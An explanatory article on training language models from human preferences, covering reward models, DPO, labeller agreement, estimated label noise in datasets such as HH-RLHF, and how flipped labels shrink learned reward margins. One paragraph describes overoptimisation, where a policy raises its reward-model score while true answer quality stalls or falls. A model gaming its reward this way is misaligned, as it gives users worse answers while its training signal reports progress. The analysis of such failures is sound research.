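# How labelling errors and weak reward models undermine training on human preferences

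## How human choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary is faithful. A person, called a labeller, compares two or more answers to the same prompt and picks the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a single score. Developers then train the chat model, called the policy, to write answers that score well.

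Human judgement reaches the finished model only through a reward model, which learns to predict labellers' choices. Errors can enter when a labeller chooses between answers, when the reward model extends those choices to new answers, and when training pushes the policy towards high scores.

### Early history

The method is older than chat models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, and about an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten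 times larger that had only imitated human summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied it to a wide range of requests, producing InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From choices to scores

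InstructGPT is still a good guide to the steps. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The fine-tuned model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

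Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of choosing one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference in reward, called the margin, equals the logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks A. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

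The example from here on is a prompt with two answers. Answer A is correct, while answer B is polished and confident but wrong. A careful judge would prefer A with probability 0.9, so the odds are 9 to 1 and the true margin is the log of those odds, ln 9, or about 2.20. At a margin of zero, the judge would prefer each answer half the time, and at a margin of 4.6, the judge would prefer A 99 times in 100.

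Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A 2.20 higher than answer B. A label favouring A then gives a loss of 0.105, and a label favouring B gives a loss of 2.303. If nine in ten labels favour A, this margin minimises the average loss, so training settles on it. A different split of labels would produce a different margin, because the loss contains no term for which answer is correct.

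Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the results of these formulas. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. A score of 3 is neither good nor bad in itself, and choices between answers to the same prompt do not determine how scores compare across prompts. Developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

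### From scores to behaviour

The simplest use of a reward model involves no further training. In best-of-n, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward. If the policy generates A half the time and B half the time, and the reward model correctly scores A higher, then drawing four answers returns A with probability 15/16. The same procedure amplifies mistakes. Suppose the policy generates B one time in ten, but the reward model wrongly scores B highest. The user then sees B 10% of the time with one draw and 81% of the time with sixteen.

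RLHF proper changes the policy itself. Training maximises the expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included this penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

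This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the starting point of their own method:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so the odds of A against B are the reference model's odds times exp(margin/β).

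If the reference model writes A and B equally often and the reward model scores A 2.20 higher than B, the solution gives odds for A of 9 to 1 at β = 1, 81 to 1 at β = 0.5, and about 3.5 billion to 1 at β = 0.1. When A is the correct answer, the strong penalty (β = 1) still leaves the policy giving the wrong answer one time in ten, while the weak penalty (β = 0.1) almost eliminates it. If the reward model mistakenly scores B 2.20 higher, the same odds favour B, and the weak penalty almost eliminates the correct answer. Choosing a safe β therefore requires some knowledge of how good the reward is.

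In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. This takes a lot of computation and needs a separate reward model throughout.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without both. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

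r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The resulting loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β · log(π/π₀) in place of r, and developers can minimise it directly on preference pairs. The policy becomes its own implicit reward model, in which an answer has a high reward when the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is.

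Label errors matter no less in DPO, which has no separate reward model, because they act on the policy directly. Each DPO update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight equal to the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the opposite choice. Once the policy has learned the true margin of 2.20, a label for A carries a weight of 0.1 and a label for B a weight of 0.9, so one mislabelled pair offsets nine correct ones.

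### Preference-based rewards in 2026

Training recipes published in 2026 use a preference-based reward model as one source of reward among several, and some omit it. One alternative is a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as running a program against tests or comparing an arithmetic answer with the known result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that uses only such checks. Every prompt in the training set could be checked this way, and the developers wanted to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

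Most of what people ask of a chat model has no such check. For these tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the grades are combined into a reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers dropped conventional reward models, which output a single number, and had the model being trained judge answers against rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. This removes much of the labelling, but it still requires a sound judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the grading model.

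Other developers mix the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a system with rule-based checkers for code and logic, a rubric judge for research reports, and, for tasks without a verifiable answer, a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. The developers trained this reward model on curated preference pairs with the same kind of loss as above. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, keeps a full RLHF stage but takes its reward model from another project, so it inherits any faults in that model's training labels. Its developers excluded prompts with complex constraints from this stage because the reward model could not judge them reliably. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's post-training data, and Google Cloud offers customers preference tuning of Gemini models on their own response pairs.

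Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a checker can measure correctness but not tone, safety or helpfulness. The recipes above mostly support this view, though DeepSeek's shows that a developer can train a model on subjective tasks with far fewer human choices than InstructGPT required.

### Four sources of failure

Where human choices do supply the reward, things can go wrong in four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

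Some label errors are random. A labeller who would normally choose A may choose B because they are tired, misread the prompt or press the wrong key. The plain Bradley-Terry model underestimates how often this happens when the margin is large. At a margin of 10, it puts the chance of choosing the worse answer at about 1 in 22,000, and no human is that dependable. To allow for such errors, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option. Because these errors follow no pattern, A still comes out ahead with enough labels, although by less than it should.

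Other errors are common to most labellers. Because B is polished and takes time to check, seven people in ten may choose it. The reward model then learns a margin of about −0.85, and a thousand more labels from the same people will only make that estimate more precise. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers judging summaries preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source, and that the models learned to copy. The researchers had collected 60,000 labels for the task, so the problem was not a shortage of data.

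People can also disagree without anyone being mistaken. Suppose answers A and B are both correct, but one is brief and the other thorough. If half the labellers choose the brief answer 90% of the time and the other half choose the thorough one 90% of the time, the pooled data show an even split and a margin of zero, even though every labeller has a strong preference. Even the labellers OpenAI screened and trained for InstructGPT agreed only about 73% of the time. Liu and colleagues think the hard question is whether the reward should represent the average person, a particular group or each individual user, which has to be decided before any statistical work.

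Finally, the reward model can be wrong even when every label is right. The answers in its training pairs usually come from an early version of the policy, and optimisation moves the policy towards answers that version seldom wrote. The scores for answers unlike any in the training pairs are guesses, and a search for the highest score tends to find answers whose scores are too high. High accuracy on held-out preference pairs does not rule out these errors, because those pairs come from the old distribution of answers. Further training can then raise the score while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

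### Two kinds of uncertainty

Several proposed remedies depend on knowing when a reward is uncertain. The uncertainty can be epistemic, which comes from limited data and could be removed with more, or aleatoric, which comes from variation in the labels themselves and remains however many labels one collects.

The example involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. After ten labels, the estimate of how often people choose A has a standard error of about 0.095, so a true rate of 0.9 is hard to tell from 0.8. After a thousand labels, the standard error is below 0.01 and the epistemic uncertainty is nearly gone. The next label still has a one in ten chance of favouring B, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

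Random slips and real disagreement show up mainly as aleatoric uncertainty, though a developer who records which labeller made each choice can explain some of the disagreement that looks like noise in pooled data. Reward-model mistakes on unfamiliar answers are epistemic, and a method that measures epistemic uncertainty can in principle flag them. When most labellers share an error, both kinds of uncertainty can be low even though the reward is wrong. If nearly everyone mistakenly chooses B and the data are plentiful, the labels vary little and the estimate is precise.

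## How human preference labels go wrong

Researchers usually judge the quality of preference labels by how often two labellers agree. If they chose between two responses at random, they would agree 50% of the time. The best-known figures come from two older studies. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues studied Reddit summaries and reported 72% agreement among their labellers and 73% among the project's researchers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among InstructGPT's own labellers and 77.3% among a second group who had not taken the screening test.

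### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose that every pair has a correct label, and that all labellers miss it independently and equally often. Call the probability of a miss ε, the flip rate. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Setting this to 0.73 gives ε ≈ 0.16, so about one label in six would be wrong. For the 77% group, ε ≈ 0.13. The equation for 0.73 also has a second solution, ε ≈ 0.84, because two people who are each wrong 84% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 84% of the time. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to determine which solution is correct.

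The summarisation data allow a rough test of the formula. An agreement rate of 72% implies an error rate of ε ≈ 0.17. If three such labellers vote, the majority errs about 7.5% of the time, and its agreement with a fourth person of the same reliability should rise to 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that a three-way vote raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted figure. They still collected only one label for most pairs, because they preferred having more comparisons to having cleaner ones.

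The formula's assumptions matter more than its fit, because labellers who make no errors could produce the same agreement rate. If 54% of the pairs contained equally good answers, and labellers picked at random on those pairs but judged the rest correctly, they would still agree 73% of the time. The improvement from voting is evidence against this extreme case, since a majority of random picks is still random. However, a milder mixture of errors and ties would be hard to rule out.

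Mistakes that labellers share make the formula underestimate the flip rate instead. If every labeller prefers the polished but wrong answer B, they agree 100% of the time and the formula gives a flip rate of zero.

The flip rate also varies between pairs. Agreement between researchers on the summarisation project ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, which corresponds to flip rates of 23% and 11%. On comparisons they had discussed, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion apparently settled most of their differences, which is consistent with many of them being oversights, but the researchers may also have persuaded each other to agree.

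### Whether people repeat their own choices

Different labellers have different tastes. Asking the same person twice removes that complication, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this on a small scale.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored facts about a user, had ten of its participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Those who had called one answer "slightly better" often did not favour it the second time. Consistency was so low that the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern when two answers have similar scores.

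In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained each decision. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

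The experiment weakens the case for a common safeguard, asking labellers for written reasons. When participants missed a swap, their explanations were about as long, and took about as much time, as explanations of their real choices. A fluent reason is therefore poor evidence that the recorded label is the one the person meant. The experiment does not show that the original labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Participants may have forgotten two unfamiliar texts, or trusted the page to show their choice correctly.

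Wu also compared the participants' choices with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The choices matched the labels 56.1% of the time, whereas Anthropic's researchers agreed with the original labellers 63% of the time.

### Experts and crowd workers

Agreement also depends on whom a developer hires. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. This is not directly comparable with the 27% disagreement in InstructGPT, because MultiPref allows ties and counts it as a disagreement when one expert chooses a tie and the other picks a winner.

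Jha compared crowd workers with experts on the 2,885 pairs where each pool agreed internally, which avoided the need for a rule to break ties. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Results were similar on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons. Across all of MultiPref, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one treats a pool whose members disagree.

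The comparison measures only how much a label depends on who assigns it. It does not show that the crowd is wrong 9.2% of the time, because experts who contradict each other on half of all pairs are a doubtful standard.

Both pools nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order on both datasets. A ranking depends on win rates, in which opposite errors cancel. If 92 of 1,000 labels comparing two models are reversed at random, some reversals help the first model and others help the second, so the net change is typically about ten wins, or one percentage point. That is too little to reorder models several points apart.

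Luck also played a part. Two of the MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates a 38% chance that they would swap places. With the same disagreement between pools, a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of at least one change in the order, and a ranking of twenty would almost certainly change.

The loss used to train a reward model has a term for every pair, so all 92 reversed labels affect training, even if the win rates don't change. Reversals scattered at random mostly shrink the margins, but if they follow a pattern, the reward model can learn it. For instance, crowd workers might favour confident answers to medical questions and cautious answers to legal ones, while experts do the reverse. The two effects could cancel in a ranking, but a reward model would learn both. Jha trained no reward models and offers this as a conjecture, but it follows from the form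 of the loss.

Replacing people with AI judges does not avoid the choice of annotator pool. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The estimator Jha had committed to in advance gave smaller gaps, of 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two judges the interval touched zero. Jha first supposed that noise was hiding part of the lean towards the crowd. If so, the most consistent judge should have leaned most, but it leaned least, and Jha withdrew the explanation. Post-training on crowd workers' labels might explain the lean, but nobody has tested this.

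A larger problem was that the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when Jha swapped the order of the two answers.

### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labellers often have no preference to record, although all of these comparisons assume that they do. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding an opinion.

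People form other preferences only when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording can change the answer. Unlike a non-attitude, a preference constructed this way still carries some information about what the person cares about.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases were selected for their inconsistency, so these proportions do not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

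In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

Inconsistency was also linked to lower harm ratings, so it did not average out as random noise would. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

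It is less clear which verdict was right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Their evidence also concerns numerical ratings, and they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier and gives more stable results.

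To the objection that the inconsistent annotators were merely inattentive, they reply that the effect persisted among people who passed attention checks. To the objection that a richer statistical model could absorb the noise, they reply that the cases need different treatment, because a developer should discard a non-attitude but may want to keep a constructed preference at a lower weight. To address cost, they suggest repeating a small subset of items. That seems a reasonable expense, given how few public datasets allow any check of this kind.

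Repeating questions would still not reveal that labellers interpret the same word differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, so a developer might personalise the model when clearer instructions would have removed the disagreement. Interviews with labellers, or statistical tests for questions that different groups read differently, can reveal the problem.

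### Disagreement as information

Other research holds that much disagreement is neither error nor confusion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people rate each answer. Labellers held clearly opposed preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers examined 50 such cases from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per case.

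| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between labellers reflects individual taste. Answers with factual or other errors accounted for only 7 of the 50 MultiPref cases and 12 of the 50 in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and labellers chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Neither choice seems like a mistake. However, Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the texts without asking the labellers, and a labeller who prefers the longer answer may like detail or may not have read it closely.

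If disagreement reflects taste, individuals should differ in repeatable ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested this on two language tasks, each with four annotators who explained their labels. On one task, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. With the average of 50 such pairs from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. People evidently have stable habits, but some of those habits concern how they write explanations, and neither task involved choosing between chatbot answers. Consistent labels can also be wrong, since a labeller can make the same mistake every time.

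Each view fits some prompts, because a split vote contains errors when one answer is wrong but mostly reflects taste when both are sound. Zhang and colleagues' evidence suggests that differences of taste are common in open-ended chat, while the high agreement after discussion in the summarisation project suggests that errors are common in tasks with explicit criteria. A dataset with one anonymous label per pair can't be used to tell errors from differences of taste. Treating every minority vote as an error, as the flip-rate formula does, overstates the number of errors and erases some of the preferences that the data should capture.

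### The labeller's state

Labellers' working conditions may also affect their judgement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that long exposure to distressing material makes labellers more likely to reward answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they report no direct evidence that this strain has altered preference labels.

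They calculate how much such a shift would matter if it exists. If a fraction f of the labels come from people in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing the warmer answer by δ, the pooled probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.12 instead of zero. Optimisation with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the warmer answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

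Collecting more labels from the same workforce would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If labellers work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 labellers provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. Labellers' taste for unconditional validation should grow with their exposure to distressing content. The other four concern finished models:

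- Extra warmth should appear on prompts about distress and stay near normal on neutral ones.
- Models whose labellers worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models should validate feelings far more than they redirect the user towards help.
- On borderline prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, they should offer support where other models give stock refusals.

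The proposed audit would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, with at least five answers to each prompt. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of the open model Tulu 3 8B.

Outsiders can run the audit, but it cannot establish the cause. A developer may have wanted a warm model, or the style may come from other training data. Only the first prediction concerns labellers directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. Stiennon and colleagues used a simpler check. They included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches to see whether labellers' preferences drifted, and the preferences stayed roughly constant. Summaries of Reddit posts are a poor test of the effects of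 distressing content, but a company could use the same method on prompts about trauma.

### Careless and hostile labelling

Two reports from the news site 404 Media describe labelling work in 2026, relying on internal documents and anonymous contractors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read a user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of answers. Because they are guessing what a stranger wants, even a careful labeller can guess wrong and give a wrong label.

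A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI to do their tasks. One contractor said managers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said its contracts forbid the practice and it removes anyone it confirms has done it. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and one internal document tells them not to use AI-detection tools because these are unreliable.

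Labels that contractors copy from an AI model can make a dataset look better. If several labellers consult the same model, they agree more often even though their labels reflect less human judgement, and the model's biases enter the data as human preferences.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. This is one anonymous account, and it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Suppose ordinary labellers have a flip rate of 16%. If 5% of the workforce chooses at random, the overall rate rises by 1.7 percentage points. If the same 5% tries to pick the worse answer, and identifies it as accurately as ordinary labellers identify the better one, the rate rises by 3.4 percentage points, twice as much.

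Screening catches some bad labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgements for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But an annotator who reads carefully to choose the worst answer would pass most attention checks, and only comparison with trusted labels is likely to expose them.

### Estimating the noise in a dataset

Most public datasets don't allow repeat tests or comparisons between labellers, so researchers estimate the share of wrong labels from the data themselves. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags examples whose label a classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 38.97% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 3.58% of those in HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. If these shares were the true error rates, HH-RLHF's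 labellers would have been wrong about eleven times as often as HelpSteer's.

The figures can't be taken literally, because a contradiction may be the classifier's mistake. If 10% of labels are wrong and the classifier is independently wrong on 20% of examples, the two conflict on 26% of examples, and fewer than a third of those conflicts involve a wrong label. The classifier can also learn a bias that labellers share, and so fail to flag the errors it causes. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, had a flagged share of only 6.09%, but that may only show that GPT-4's ratings are predictable, whether or not they are right.

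The two datasets also differ in that HelpSteer contains ratings of single answers, which Pan and colleagues divided at the median into good and bad, while HH-RLHF contains choices between two answers. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) puts the HH-RLHF training set at about 161,000 pairs. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, almost exactly twice that number, which suggests that they treated each answer as a separate example. A classifier would then have to guess whether an answer was preferred without seeing the other one, and a mediocre answer can be preferred to a bad one. Many correct labels could be flagged this way.

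Other methods give lower figures for HH-RLHF. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25% of the labels are wrong, using a version of DPO that tolerates such errors. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the labels and found that the model scored the rejected answer higher in 25% of pairs. The same procedure gave 20% for the Reddit summaries, close to the 17% that the agreement formula implies.

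| Evidence on HH-RLHF | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 38.97% | Samples whose label a classifier confidently contradicts |
| *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* | About 25% | Share of wrong labels estimated during robust DPO training |
| *RLTHF* | 25% | Pairs on which a reward model prefers the rejected answer |
| 63% agreement, reported by Wu | About 25% | Flip rate implied by the agreement formula |
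| 56.1% agreement, measured by Wu | 44% | Choices by new participants that differ from the recorded label |

Three of these figures are 25%, but the agreement formula counts every difference of taste as an error, and the other two estimates depend on what a model could learn from the same labels. *RLTHF* does offer some evidence that the model's judgments were better than the labels they contradicted, since training with DPO gave better results with those labels reversed than with the originals.

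The effects of labelling errors can be hard to distinguish from those of closely matched answers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly flipped labels in several datasets and found that the predictions of reward models trained on HH-RLHF moved towards 50% sooner than those of models trained on most of the other datasets. It suggests that HH-RLHF's original labels may be noisier, but it also reports that the dataset contains many more pairs of similar answers. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, predictions would be uncertain even if every labeller had judged carefully.

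A more direct approach is to label part of the data again. *Two Minds Better Than One* suggests giving a random 5% to human experts or a stronger model. Even 1,000 pairs would be enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. To infer an error rate from that, a developer still has to trust the second set of judges, and the MultiPref results show how much the answer can change depending on which people the developer chooses.

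## What wrong labels do to a reward model

A reward model learns from the share of labels that each answer receives, so wrong labels do their damage by changing that share. Suppose a careful judge would choose answer A with probability p, and the flip rate is ε. A label favours A if the judge chose A and the label is right, or if the judge chose B and the label is wrong. The share of labels for A is therefore

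p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

Subtracting one half from both sides makes the effect easier to see:

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, and the answer that careful judges prefer still gets most of the labels. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the other answer gets most of them.

In the running example, p is 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the share of labels for A falls to 0.74, and the learned margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Even if every careful judge chose A, only 80% of the labels would favour A, so the learned margin cannot exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here.

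| Careful judges who choose A | True margin | Learned at ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 100% (upper limit) | unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Wrong labels shrink large reward margins the most. At a label error rate of ε = 0.2, a margin of 0.41 shrinks to 59% of its size and a margin of 4.60 shrinks to 29%. A serious fault in an answer then lowers its reward only a little more than a moderate fault does.

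This affects the policy through the exponential formula for the best policy. At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the odds of A over the other answer by about 8 instead of 81. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the trained policy gives the wrong one 11% of the time instead of 1.2%. A developer could restore the factor of 81 by lowering β to 0.24, but no single value of β corrects every pair. At 0.24, the reward would still favour the better answer too weakly in pairs with a true margin of 4.60, and slightly too strongly in pairs with a true margin of 0.41.

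Random flips also increase the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better. A flip rate of ε multiplies the gap between A's share and one half by 1 − 2ε, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The comparison therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

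### Errors that depend on the pair

All of this assumes one flip rate for the whole dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, consider that unrealistic and give each pair its own flip rate ε. Long answers, for example, take more effort to compare, so labellers may mislabel those pairs more often.

The formula stays the same, but the share of labels for the better answer can now fall below 0.5 on a single pair. Suppose labellers misjudge the pair of A and B 60% of the time. The share of labels for A is then 0.42, the learned margin is −0.32, and the reward model prefers B, the wrong answer. With 100 labels, the chance that most of them favour A is still about one in twenty. With 1,000 labels, it is below one in a million.

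An average flip rate can hide pairs that labellers misjudge more often than not. If labellers misjudge nine-tenths of the pairs 10% of the time and the remaining tenth 60% of the time, the overall flip rate is 15%. With enough labels, a uniform rate of 15% would not reverse the preference in any pair, but this mixture would reverse it in one pair in ten.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, illustrate the difference with two requests. In the first, the user wants to move an appointment to 10 AM and one answer says 2 PM, an error almost any labeller will catch. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other sympathy, and labellers disagree about which is better. Pan and colleagues treat the practical answer as truly better, so they count votes for sympathy as noise, but those votes could equally reflect honest differences of taste.

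The labels alone don't show whether annotators disagree because of errors or because the true preference is weak. A share of 0.74, for example, could come from a true preference of 0.90 with 20% of labels flipped, or from a true preference of 0.74 with none flipped. *CleanRM* therefore relies on a small set of trusted labels. Identifying which individual labels are reversed is also difficult. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that when a label is as likely to be reversed as not, even someone who knew the true margin d would misclassify at least a share 1/(1 + e^|d|) of single labels, or about one in ten at a margin of 2.20.

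Error rates above 50% occur in real data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels on simulated robot-hand tasks with the tasks' programmed reward. The labels contradicted the reward on 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in another. These are averages over robot movements, and people may have been judging something the reward did not measure, so the figures are weak evidence about error rates on chat answers.

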